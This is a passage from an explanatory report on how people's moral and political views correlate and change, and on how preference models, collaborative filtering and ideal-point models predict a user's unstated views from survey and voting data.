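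Such a scale can also look more informative than it is when its questions overlap with the ones it is used to predict. The questionnaire asks whether chastity is an important virtue, so the answers might well predict views on sexual policy. That may still help a developer who wants a good guess, but it isn't evidence that a general moral concern lies behind both views. People's answers to the questionnaire also vary between occasions, which limits how well any of its scores can predict other views.

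### People trained to be consistent

Ordinary people's moral views might be loosely connected because few people have had to work through what a principle implies. Among 81 moral philosophers, whose job is to do this, Kahane and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between support for instrumental harm and support for impartial beneficence. With a correlation that strong, someone's side on one predicts their side on the other about 77% of the time.

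The training may not explain the high correlation. The researchers deliberately recruited from centres that lean towards utilitarianism and from others that oppose it, and having many committed people on both sides raises the correlation. Graduate students' views were also almost as closely linked as their seniors' (0.74 against 0.78). Either the training works early, or people with consistent views are more likely to study moral philosophy.

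A 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, reached a broader group. It put up to 100 questions to 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of those invited. Two of the questions were the footbridge case and the original trolley problem, in which one can divert the trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. Of the 377 who would push the man, 370 would also divert the trolley. Of the 1,060 who would divert it, 690 would not push. (These counts leave out philosophers who gave neither a yes nor a no.)

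The correlation in these counts is only 0.32, but with such uneven splits it couldn't have exceeded 0.34. A philosopher who would push would almost certainly also divert the trolley, but there is only about a 35% chance that one who would divert would also push. A correlation is the same in both directions, so a model that stored only the correlation would lose this difference.

Even a person's explicit moral theory is an imperfect guide to their verdict on a particular case. Consequentialists, including utilitarians, hold that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. In PhilPapers' figures, 230 of 482 consequentialists (48%) would push, compared with 115 of 845 other philosophers (14%). That is a large difference, but "don't push" is still the better guess for both groups, so knowing whether a philosopher is a consequentialist leaves accuracy at 74%, the same as guessing "don't push" for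 everyone. Knowing whether a philosopher would push is more useful for guessing whether they are a consequentialist, raising accuracy from 64% to 72%. Some of the consequentialists who refuse to push may be rule utilitarians, who judge an act by whether it follows rules that would do the most good if widely adopted.

Some of the strongest correlations in the survey are between abstract positions. Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, correlated at 0.60 with cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs and can be true or false. One might have expected a higher figure, since it is hard to hold the first view without the second. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists a similar figure, 0.56, from the 2009 survey. Belief in God correlated at −0.65 with the view that abortion is permissible in the first three months of pregnancy.

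But these are among the highest of several thousand correlations. Belief in God, the best single predictor, accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in philosophers' other answers. Ten answers, each added because it explained the most remaining variation, together accounted for 11.9%. These low figures suggest that being trained to argue consistently doesn't give people a single outlook that determines their answers to every question. They don't show that philosophers' moral views in particular are unconnected, because many of the questions were about topics such as time, perception or language.

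Some of the link between the two trolley cases also depended on the order of the questions. Among philosophers who would not push, 84% would divert the trolley if they had seen the trolley problem first, but only 67% if they had seen the footbridge case first. Nearly all of those who would push chose to divert in either order. The gap between pushers and non-pushers was therefore about 16 points when the trolley problem came first and 31 when the footbridge case did. Some respondents who had just refused to kill one person to save five evidently felt bound to refuse again. A model that learns how views go together from answers given in sequence may partly be learning how people keep their answers consistent within a questionnaire.

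### Modelling one person's choices

Researchers can also fit a model directly to a person's decisions instead of using general scales. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and Abeliuk (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, did this for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Their model gives each outcome a utility, which is a weighted sum of the things the person cares about, such as the number of lives saved or the age of those who die. The greater the difference in utility between two outcomes, the more likely the person is to choose the one with the higher utility.

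A few choices aren't enough to estimate many weights, so the model is hierarchical. It assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution for their group, and it estimates the group and the individual together. With few choices, the estimate for a person stays near the group average. With more, it moves towards the weights their own choices suggest. Suppose the group's average weight on youth is 1, with a standard deviation of 1 between people, and one person's choices suggest a weight of 3, with a standard error of 1. A simple version of the model estimates that person's weight as 2. If further choices still suggest 3 but halve the standard error, the estimate rises to 2.6.

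If the group distribution also includes which weights tend to rise and fall together, a person's choices about age can help estimate how much they care about obeying the law. This is constraint between weights rather than opinions. Kim and colleagues report that a limited number of choices is enough for a useful description of a person's values. However, the method is limited by the quality of those choices, and it assumes that the person would make much the same ones on another day.

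### Whether people repeat their choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested that assumption by asking people the same questions up to ten times in two weeks. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

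Three of the six pairs were easy, and in the larger study participants made their own usual choice on these at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20, but B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more. Participants chose A 63% of the time. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, because the software asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Choices were less stable when people found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

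The most stable answers are to questions on which nearly everyone agrees, so they reveal almost nothing about the individual. To learn how people differ, a preference model needs their answers to hard cases, where they are less likely to give the same answer twice. Answers to sacrificial dilemmas also change. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

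Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give the same answer twice only 76% of the time, because they can depart from their usual choice on either occasion. The average rises to roughly 80% after accounting for differences between participants, some of whom never changed their answers while others changed them often. So a model that reproduced every hard choice from one session would match only about 80% of the choices from the next, while a model that had learned each person's usual choice would match about 86%.

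If the changes are random slips, asking more questions will average them out. But Boerstler and colleagues suspect that people weigh the patients' features differently from day to day, because models they fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions. This evidence isn't conclusive, since models fitted to 60 noisy choices would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed. If people do shift between days, asking more questions on the same day won't help much, because the same shift affects all the answers.

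Spreading questions over several days can give a more accurate estimate of how much weight a person usually puts on a feature. If that weight varies between days with a variance of 1, and each choice adds independent noise with a variance of 10, asking 60 questions on one day gives an error variance of 1 + 10/60, or 1.17. Asking six questions on each of ten days reduces it to 1/10 + 10/60, or 0.27. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's choices about kidney allocation repeatedly over time, so that passing judgements count for less.

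Day-to-day changes, such as mood, can also make two views appear linked when a person's settled opinions on them are unrelated. Someone in a forgiving mood may be more lenient towards both a patient with a criminal record and a patient who drank heavily. Within a single sitting, leniency on crime would then predict leniency on drinking. A researcher can remove the effect of the shared mood by correlating people's answers about crime on one day with their answers about drinking on another.

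## Experiments that change one view and measure the rest

Suppose an assistant keeps a profile of a user who favours gun control, and has guessed from this that they also favour a carbon tax. After a burglary, the user decides that gun laws are too strict and tells the assistant. Should the assistant change its guess about the carbon tax?

A correlation between a user's views on guns and carbon doesn't show whether changing one would change the other, because several causes could produce it. The view on carbon might rest on the view on guns, in which case it should change too. Both might come from a general trust in government, which could stay the same even if a burglary changed the user's view on guns. Or the user might have picked up both views from the same friends. A survey taken on a single day can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only static constraint. To find out whether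 the constraint is also dynamic, researchers have to change one view and see whether the others change.

### Where constraint comes from

Converse described logical, psychological and social sources of constraint.

Constraint is logical when some combinations of views contradict each other, as with higher spending, lower taxes and a better budget balance. But people have to consider the views together to notice the contradiction. Converse cites an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the propositions of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. He never pointed out the connections, but when the students answered again a week later, they were more consistent.

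Psychological constraint comes from a broad value that seems to tie many specific opinions together. Converse's example is social Darwinism, whose belief in the survival of the fittest can make opposition to many kinds of public assistance feel like one position. Such links can feel logical to the people who hold them, but other people connect the same ideas differently. For example, the Shakers, an American religious sect, withdrew from the world much as the Amish did, but they prized labour-saving machines and built a prototype of the washing machine.

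Social constraint comes from shared interests and ready-made packages of ideas. Converse expected that most Americans of his day had absorbed the idea that communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain why. In newer evidence for this source, Elder and O'Brian report in *Social Groups as the Source of Political Belief Systems* that Americans who know which social groups support and oppose a policy tend to have more coherent views.

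How a change of mind spreads should depend on what connects the views. Someone who gives up a premise should also give up the conclusion, at least once they notice the connection. If a broad value links two views, changing one need not affect the other unless the value itself has changed. If the views came as a package, the rest may stay as long as the person's friends or party still expect them.

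### Four op-eds and sixteen questions

The most direct test is Coppock and Green's *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (2022). They randomly assigned people either to a control group or to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces. Each piece made a libertarian case on one issue: transport spending, a flat tax, veterans' health care or the financial industry. Everyone then answered four questions on each of the four issues. Since all the pieces criticised government waste or interference in markets, readers who generalised from one should have become more libertarian on the other issues.

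Coppock and Green ran the experiment on two online samples of the public, recruited through Mechanical Turk and Lucid, and on a sample of elites. The elites were congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. Of the elites, 71% had a graduate degree and 97% read the news at least daily. The effects below are in standard deviations. The last column gives the average effect on the other issues as a share of the effect on the op-ed's own issue.

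| Sample | People | Average correlation between issues | Effect on own issue | Effect on other issues | Spillover (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elites | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

For the three samples combined, the estimated spillover was 1.4%, with an interval from −8% to 6%. Of the 48 effects on the op-eds' own issues, 39 were statistically significant. Only nine of the 144 effects on other issues were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Coppock and Green interviewed people again after ten days and after a month. The effects on the op-eds' own issues were smaller but still present, and views on the other issues still had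 not shifted to match.

So reading one op-ed changed opinions on one subject, but the views may still have been connected, since weakly linked views would produce only a small spillover. If two views were correlated only because people based one on the other, moving the first by one unit would move the second by roughly the correlation. The predicted spillover is then 6% on Mechanical Turk and 22% among elites, both inside the intervals. Correcting for noise in the answers, using the retest reliability of 0.76 that Park and colleagues found, raises the predictions to about 8% and 29%, close to the upper ends of the intervals.

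In the Mechanical Turk sample, the first change was large enough to reveal a substantial spillover, since anything above about 9% would fall outside the interval. The elites' views moved only half as far, and a spillover of 25% would still fit the data, so their first change may have been too small to reveal one. Coppock and Green find it puzzling that elites have correlated views without dynamic constraint, but their elite sample is too imprecise to show that elites lack dynamic constraint.

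### Views that are more closely linked

Coppock and Green therefore also studied more strongly linked views. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. A randomly chosen group saw a version about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions", and their agreement was 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale. In a replication with 2,954 people, the difference was 0.41 points. Everyone then answered questions about same-sex marriage and Christian prayer in schools. Answers to these questions and the one about employers correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.7.

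If those correlations arose entirely because people's other views depend on their view about employers, the replication should have produced shifts of about 0.12 to 0.29 points. Answers to the three questions with seven-point scales shifted by 0.05, −0.01 and 0.02, and the upper bounds of the 95% intervals ranged from 0.13 to 0.22. This is good evidence against the larger predicted shifts but not against the smaller ones. The fourth question asked whether officials with religious objections should be excused from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. Support fell by 3.8 percentage points, whereas a spillover would have raised it.

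A bigger difficulty is that the extra words change the question. Someone may already have believed that religious employers deserve an exemption and other employers don't. They would agree more with the religious version without having changed their mind, so there would be no reason to expect their other answers to change.

Coppock and Green's last test avoids this problem. It repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed people a graph of US income inequality. One version had a vertical axis from 0 to 100, which made the rise look small, and the other had a cropped axis, which made it look dramatic. The share of people who believed that inequality had risen was higher with the cropped graph, by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the replication. Support for the fairness of the economic system was lower, by 0.18 standard deviations (standard error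 0.10) in the original and 0.07 (0.07) in the replication.

Coppock and Green call these effects small and close to zero, but both are in the direction dynamic constraint predicts. The precision-weighted average of the two results is a fall of 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.01. Only about a quarter of people changed their belief about inequality. If the graph affected views of fairness only through that belief, those views fell by about 0.4 standard deviations among the people who changed it, though the fall could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 0.9. This experiment produced the largest first change, and its results also allow for the largest spillover.

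Coppock and Green concede that people who change their minds easily may also be the ones whose views are least connected. Someone with a tightly organised outlook might not be persuaded by the op-ed, so the experiment would not show what happens when such a person does change their mind.

### Making the connection visible

Perhaps people don't adjust their other views because they never think of them. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, starts from the idea that it takes effort to search one's other beliefs for inconsistencies. In his model, a person with beliefs ρᵢ and ρⱼ brings the second into line with the first only if

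λ(ρᵢ − ρⱼ)² > ck

where λ is how much inconsistency bothers them, k is the effort of searching, and c is a number that falls below 1 when something reminds them of the connection. Because the gap is squared, a small change can have no effect on the second belief while a change twice as large brings it fully into line. With λ = 1 and ck = 0.05, for example, a gap of 0.2 changes nothing, but a gap of 0.4 is enough. If people are like this, experiments with modest persuasion will show no spillover even among views that would move together after a deeper change of mind.

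To test the role of reminders, Keskintürk showed 2,414 Americans information about either income inequality or social mobility, and told some of them that experts think the two may be linked. The information changed beliefs about the topic it covered but had no detectable effect on beliefs about the other, with or without the reminder. The estimates for people who saw the reminder were in the expected direction but very imprecise, so they don't show that reminders have no effect.

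Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, did find spillovers. In two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, they measured many attitudes and mapped them as a network, with closely related attitudes near each other. They later changed people's attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, typically by more if they were closer to the target in the network. Correlations between attitudes at one point in time may therefore help predict which others will change when one does, at least among closely related attitudes.

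But a spillover can occur even if neither view depends on the other. A text meant to change someone's view of crime might also directly change their view of policing. Coppock and Green list 17 causal arrangements in which a treatment affects both attitudes, and only eight involve dynamic constraint. Ruling out a spillover would be more informative than finding one, but it would require a sufficiently precise experiment. The published record may also be incomplete, since Keskintürk reports that researchers who look for dynamic constraint usually get mixed or negative results and don't publish them.

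### Pressure to be consistent

If politically active people don't reach consistent views by reasoning, other people may be pressuring them to be consistent. Coppock and Green tested such pressure on people who said they wanted a smaller government but higher education spending, or a larger government but lower education spending. In two surveys, 30% and 24% of respondents contradicted themselves in this way. A randomly chosen half of them then read a message that pointed out the contradiction and asked about education spending again.

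All participants then said whether they wanted more or less spending on five other programmes, such as Medicare and defence. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five), the message moved supporters of smaller government towards cuts by 0.17 in one survey and 0.15 in the other, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.03. On average, this group still leaned towards increases. Supporters of larger government moved towards more spending, but there were too few of them for a clear result.

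Coppock and Green suggest that politicians are more consistent because colleagues, interest groups and commentators constantly correct them in this way. That is plausible, but their study tested the message only on the public. The message also repeated people's own general principle, so it may have worked by reminding them of it rather than by embarrassing them.

Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, looked for unspoken group pressure. They asked 497 American liberals and 464 conservatives for their own positions on 16 issues, and how much others in their group would approve of their voting for a candidate who took a given position. To discourage people from projecting their own opinions, the researchers offered some participants $2 for matching their group's most common answer.

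A random half of the participants answered the questions about their group first. Their own positions were closer to what they thought the group expected, by 0.28 points among liberals and 0.22 among conservatives on a scale from 0 to 10, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, on specific immigration and gay rights policies, thinking about the group first made people 10% to 16% less likely to choose a policy that departed from its norm, although the result for conservatives on gay rights could have been due to chance.

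These people had received no argument or new information, so the change supports Converse's view that much constraint is social. Groenendyk and colleagues found no significant effect among people who identified with neither side, which they take as evidence that group identity was responsible. But the estimate for that group was −0.08 with a p-value of 0.67, which implies a confidence interval wide enough to include the effect among liberals. The result therefore can't rule out a simpler explanation, such as people repeating numbers they had just used on a similar scale.

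Nearly everyone departed from their group's norm on at least one issue. On average, liberals knew they were doing so in 37% of cases and conservatives in 39%. A single left-right factor explained 52% of the variation in what people thought their group expected, but only 37% of the variation in their own positions. A preference model that learned what liberals are supposed to think would therefore overestimate how well a liberal's views predict one another.

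### Updating a stored profile

When a user changes one view, these experiments give an assistant little reason to assume that the user's other views have changed with it. The assistant can still revise its guesses about those other views, because the new answer is also evidence about what the user believed all along.

In the model from Lauderdale and colleagues, answers on two different issues correlated at about 0.14 on average. Suppose the assistant knows only that the user is one standard deviation above average in support for gun control. Its best guess is that they are 0.14 standard deviations above average on another issue that leans the same way. The user then moves to one standard deviation below average on gun control. If the assistant deletes the old answer and starts again, its guess becomes −0.14. But if the user's general outlook hasn't changed, the old and new answers are equally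 good evidence about that outlook, so they cancel out and the best guess is 0. The guess moves half as far, and it moves only because the assistant has more evidence, since the user's view on the other issue hasn't changed.

This matters less when the profile contains more of the user's views. With twelve other typical answers in the profile, replacing the old gun-control answer would shift the guess by about 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.28. If the user has stated a view on carbon taxes, the assistant should normally keep that view in the profile until they say otherwise.

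The assistant can infer more from the user's reason for changing their mind than from the change itself. Changing their mind about guns after a burglary suggests a change specific to guns. A user who says they have left their church or no longer trust the government may have changed the outlook behind many of their opinions, and the assistant would do better to ask about those again than to infer them from the old correlations. Coppock and Green's spending experiment suggests that pointing out an apparent inconsistency between the new view and an old one while asking may itself change the user's answer.

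## Collaborative filtering on votes and survey answers

*Collaborative filtering* predicts a person's missing answers from the answers of people who otherwise answered similarly. It uses the correlations among all the issues at once and combines all the person's answers into one prediction.

### From a table with gaps to a prediction

Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each issue. A cell contains 1 if the person took the right-wing side and −1 if they took the left-wing side, but most cells are empty. *Matrix factorisation*, a common form of collaborative filtering, gives each person a short list of numbers, or vector, and gives each issue a vector of the same length. With two numbers in each, the predicted answer is

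ŷ = b + x₁a₁ + x₂a₂

The x's are the person's positions on two latent factors, the a's measure how strongly the issue depends on each factor, and b measures how far overall opinion on the issue leans right. For a person at (1.5, −0.5) and an evenly divided issue (b = 0) with the vector (0.1, 0.8), the prediction is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25, a slight lean to the left.

Nobody supplies these vectors. The model looks for the ones that minimise

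Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖a‖²)

where the first sum covers only the filled cells. *Factorbird* (2014), an article on fitting such models to very large tables, describes this penalised squared error as the standard approach. One way to minimise it is to start with random vectors, adjust the people while holding the issues fixed, then adjust the issues while holding the people fixed, and repeat. People who answer alike end up with similar vectors. With 1,000 people, 100 issues and two factors, the model has only 2,300 numbers with which to describe 100,000 cells, so it has to rely on patterns that many people share.

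The penalty, whose strength is λ, prevents a few answers from producing an extreme estimate. Suppose there is one factor, every issue has a = 0.5 and b = 0, and a new user gives one right-wing answer, coded as 1. Without a penalty, the best-fitting position is 2, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. With λ = 1, it is 0.4. After ten right-wing answers, it rises to 1.4 because the additional answers counteract the penalty.

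### A user who has answered only economic questions

For example, the two factors might be economic and cultural, each with a standard deviation of 1 across the population. A user's answers to many economic questions place them 1.5 units to the right, but they have answered no cultural questions. If the factors correlate at 0.2, the best guess of the user's cultural position is 1.5 × 0.2 = +0.3. If they correlate at −0.2, the best guess is −0.3.

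A factorisation can store that correlation in the issue vectors. Let the first number in each person's vector be their economic position, and the second be the part of their cultural position that is unrelated to it. A typical cultural question then has the vector (0.2, 0.98). The user's economic answers give no information about the second number, so the penalty leaves it at 0, and the prediction is 1.5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.98 = 0.3. This assumes that the two numbers are uncorrelated and equally spread across people, but the plain penalty above doesn't guarantee an equal spread. In a symmetrical version of the example, with many questions of each kind and a light penalty, the prediction would be +0.15, which has the right sign but only about half the right size.

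Even the full +0.3 is a weak guess, because under joint normality only about 62% of people with this economic position are right of centre on culture. In a country where the correlation is −0.2, the same guess would be right for only 38% of such users. More economic answers wouldn't help, because they would only confirm an economic position the model has already estimated. An answer to one cultural question would give direct evidence about the user's cultural position.

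### Legislators' votes

Political scientists have fitted almost the same model to legislators' votes since the 1980s. In the ideal-point model, as Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, set it out, the probability that a legislator votes yes on a bill is

σ(xa + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The legislator's ideal point is x, a is the bill's polarity (how sharply it divides left from right) and b is its popularity. With more than one dimension, xa becomes the same sum of products as in matrix factorisation.

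Analysts usually assume that ideal points and bill parameters follow standard normal distributions, rather than adding an explicit penalty. The effect is much the same, because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from zero. Finding the most probable ideal points therefore means penalising their squares.

A one-dimensional model fitted to the votes of the US House of Representatives in 2009 and 2010 reproduced 98% of them. Some of those votes could be predicted without knowing anything about the legislator, since nearly everyone usually supported bills to name post offices, for example. The model did much worse with members whose views didn't fit on a single dimension. It reproduced only 83.3% of the votes of Baron Hill, a Democrat who supported gun rights and opposed adoption by same-sex couples.

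Gerrish and Blei therefore let a legislator's position shift with the subject of the bill:

σ((x + z·θ)a + b)

The vector θ gives the share of a bill's text about each of 74 issues. The researchers estimated these shares with a topic model (a statistical method that sorts words into subjects). The vector z holds the legislator's shift on each issue. A legislator at 1.0 overall who shifts by −0.8 on health would vote on a bill that is half about health as if they were at 0.6. The model assumes that most shifts are close to zero, so it takes repeated evidence to produce a large estimated shift on an issue.

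On a 2009–2010 resolution praising AmeriCorps, a national service programme, the ordinary model got 31 of 408 votes wrong, while the adjusted model got one wrong. But these votes were in the training data, where extra parameters always help.

The gain on withheld votes was tiny. Gerrish and Blei used votes from both chambers between 1999 and 2010, and scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual vote. In the 2009–2010 House, the average rose from −0.077 to −0.076, which means the typical probability given to the correct vote rose from 92.6% to 92.7%. The largest improvement in any two-year period was from about 85.7% to 86.0%. Adjusting positions changed 14,347 yes-or-no predictions on withheld votes from wrong to right and 8,304 from right to wrong, and left about 5.7 million unchanged, for a net gain of about one vote in a thousand. (The data contained only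 1.2 million votes, so these counts must include some of them several times.)

The gain seems to come from the issues, because it disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the issues among the bills. It was largest on procedural votes, such as whether to adjourn, when members followed their party more closely than usual. Much of what the model learned was therefore about party discipline rather than personal conviction. The adjustments mattered more for a few unusual members. For Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed military involvement abroad, the share of votes the model reproduced rose from 83.8% to 87.9%, though these were again votes used to fit the model.

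Issue adjustments should be more useful for ordinary citizens. The shifts in z resemble the idiosyncratic part of citizens' opinions, which accounted for 42% of the variation in their answers in the model from Lauderdale and colleagues. But the shifts are difficult to learn, because an assistant might hear a user's view on immigration only once, whereas a member of the House could cast hundreds of recorded votes in two years, several on the same issue.

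### Gaps in a national survey

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) tested how well a model predicts different kinds of missing survey answers. They used 68,846 Americans' answers to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021, and reduced the answers to each question to two options. About two thirds of the questions were about attitudes, and most of the rest were about behaviour.

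Their model represents each person, question and survey year as a vector of 50 numbers. It learns the vectors for people and years from the answers, as matrix factorisation would. For each question, it runs the wording through Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and learns to compress the result into 50 numbers. A neural network then combines the three vectors, which allows more complicated interactions than a sum of products. Because a question's vector comes from its wording, the model can make predictions for questions that nobody in its training data has answered.

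Kim and Lee scored it by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no". Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the model has to predict | Kim and Lee's model | Matrix factorisation | Yearly averages within 5 points of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered missing answers | 0.868 | 0.856 | 91.9% |
| A question left out for a whole year | 0.862 | 0.807 | 73.6% |
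| A question nobody has answered | 0.701 | – | 17.5% |

When the missing answers were scattered, matrix factorisation did almost as well as the model that also used a language model, so nearly all the useful information was evidently in the table of answers. The wording of a question seems to help more when the question is missing for a whole year, but how much more is uncertain. Kim and Lee report 0.807 for matrix factorisation in one comparison and 0.728 in another, where their own model scores 0.829.

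These scores reflect information about questions as well as people, since a model can rank many answers correctly just from how popular each statement is. To separate the two, Kim and Lee shuffled the vectors for people, so that the model predicted each person's answers from somebody else's vector. The AUC for questions left out for a year fell from 0.857 to 0.720. Information about the individual therefore added at most about 0.14, since a model trained without any vectors for people would probably beat one given the wrong ones. The score of 0.701 for unasked questions is lower than the score with the wrong person's vector, so it isn't by itself evidence that the model captured much about the individual's view.

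Predictions for unasked questions were also poor for the population as a whole. The predicted share of people agreeing was within five percentage points of the true share for only about one question in six. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, did about as well on individuals, with 70.3% accuracy compared with 67.2%. However, Kim and Lee gave it each person's answers to the ten questions that correlated most strongly with the target, and researchers couldn't identify those ten for a question that no one had answered.

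The model predicted issues tied to ideology only slightly better than other issues. There was a rank correlation of 0.225 between how strongly a question was related to people's placement of themselves from liberal to conservative and how well the model predicted it, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between questions. The model was also predicting behaviour and factual knowledge, for which age or religious practice could be as useful as ideology. It didn't depend on near-duplicates of the target question. When the researchers removed the 50 questions most closely correlated with the one on same-sex marriage, performance on that question fell only marginally.

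The people who were easiest to predict were similar to those whose views earlier research had found to be more tightly linked. Strong partisans were more predictable than independents, and AUC was 0.028 higher for people with graduate degrees than for people who hadn't finished high school. Predictions were less accurate for racial minorities than for white respondents. Matrix factorisation, which uses no text, produced similar gaps, so the language model's training data probably isn't the main cause. The gaps could reflect differences in how tightly each group's views are linked, but a model fitted mostly to white respondents may also miss links that are strong among other people.

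Predictions improve with more questions, but with diminishing returns. Kim and Lee estimate an AUC of 0.83 with 50 questions and a peak of 0.88 with 200. Few users would tell an assistant their position on even 50 issues.

### Voting advice applications

Voting advice applications ask people about policy and recommend the parties or candidates whose answers are closest to theirs. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) describes Smartvote, a Swiss application with a full questionnaire of 75 questions and a rapid version of 30. A voter who takes the rapid version leaves 45 questions unanswered, and collaborative filtering could predict the missing answers from those of voters who completed the full questionnaire.

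Other applications might choose the questions for each voter. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), adaptive questionnaires pick the next question based on the voter's earlier answers, and balance how much information they collect against how accurate the recommendation is. In the earlier example, an adaptive questionnaire would move from taxes to a cultural issue once the voter's economic position was clear.

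Accuracy here means recommending the party or candidate that the full questionnaire would have recommended, which is easier than predicting the missing answers. If a voter is much closer to one party than to any other, a short questionnaire can identify that party even when the guesses about individual issues are often wrong. Recommendations also depend on how the application measures closeness, and researchers using Smartvote data have found that small changes to the measure or the weights can alter them substantially. Published scores for predicting the skipped answers seem to be scarce, so these applications show a use for the method but provide little evidence of how well it works.

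### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, uses the same factorisation in Community Notes, a programme in which users write notes that correct misleading posts and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. Community Notes estimates the part of a rating that comes from the rater's viewpoint so that it can discount that part, whereas a recommender system would predict which notes each person would like and show them those.

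Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original system, which predicts a rating as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and fᵤfₙ is the match between the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The note's own intercept, iₙ, serves as its score for everyone. According to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), this score is roughly the average of the note's ratings after subtracting leniency and viewpoint match.

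Wojcik and colleagues penalize intercepts more heavily (0.15) than viewpoints (0.03), so the model explains ratings by viewpoint where possible. Suppose that μ is 0.5, raters are neither lenient nor harsh, and their viewpoints are fixed at +1 or −1. If ten raters at +1 all call a note helpful (a rating of 1), the best fit gives the note a viewpoint of 0.42 and an intercept of 0.08. If five of the ten are at −1 instead and all ten still call the note helpful, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, and the intercept is 0.49. The system labeled a note helpful only if its intercept was at least 0.40, so only the note with support from both sides would qualify.

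Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater a single viewpoint number because a second added little in their small dataset. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) used far more ratings and found that a second number clearly improved predictions of withheld ratings, while a third barely helped.

They then tested whether raters' positions on some topics could predict their ratings on others. They removed all notes on COVID and Ukraine and learned raters' positions from eight other topics, including immigration, guns and climate. Holding those positions fixed, they estimated vectors for the COVID and Ukraine notes from half of the ratings on each topic and predicted the other half. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on a scale from 0 to 1.

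| Factors | All topics | COVID | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (averages only) | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.383 |
| One | 0.309 | 0.335 | 0.352 |
| Two | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.282 |
| Three | 0.289 | not tested | not tested |

Predicting ratings from raters' positions on other topics reduced squared error by about half on COVID notes and by 46% on Ukraine notes. The left-right factor alone would have reduced it by 24% and 16%, missing most of what could be predicted. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled raters' positions on the second factor, it no longer improved the predictions. They interpret the second factor in their main analysis as trust in institutions, but they caution that the one that carried over to COVID and Ukraine notes may be different.

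Prediction across issues was much stronger here than in the surveys of the public, but there are reasons to doubt it would be as strong elsewhere. The raters are volunteers who care enough about public controversies to judge other people's corrections. They also rated whether notes were helpful rather than stating their own positions on vaccine mandates or military aid.

### New users, new issues and missing answers

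A user who has answered nothing has a vector of zeros, so the model predicts the average answer on every issue. With a few answers, the penalty still keeps the user close to the centre. In Community Notes data, this makes the whole population of raters appear as a single cluster in the middle of the left-right factor, although raters with at least 50 ratings form two camps. An assistant therefore needs to store how uncertain a user's position is as well as the position itself, or it will confuse a user it barely knows with a committed moderate. The same problem affects reward models that share information between users through factors.

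A new issue has no vector. A model can estimate one from the wording, but Kim and Lee's results for unasked questions suggest that this is unreliable. It is safer to ask some people the question first. The model can then use their answers to learn how the issue relates to each factor and predict everyone else's view. In Kim and Lee's data, predicted yearly averages were close to the actual ones even for questions with only one other year of answers in the training data, but predictions for individuals may be less accurate.

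Missing answers are hardest to fill in when people skip a question because of their view on it. Suppose that half of 1,000 people favour a policy, but opponents find their view embarrassing. If 90% of supporters and 60% of opponents answer, the model is trained on 450 answers in favour and 300 against, so 60% of the answers it is given are in favour. Only 50 of the 250 people who didn't answer are in favour, so the model would be wrong about most of them. A test on withheld answers wouldn't reveal this, because a researcher can withhold only the answers that people gave.

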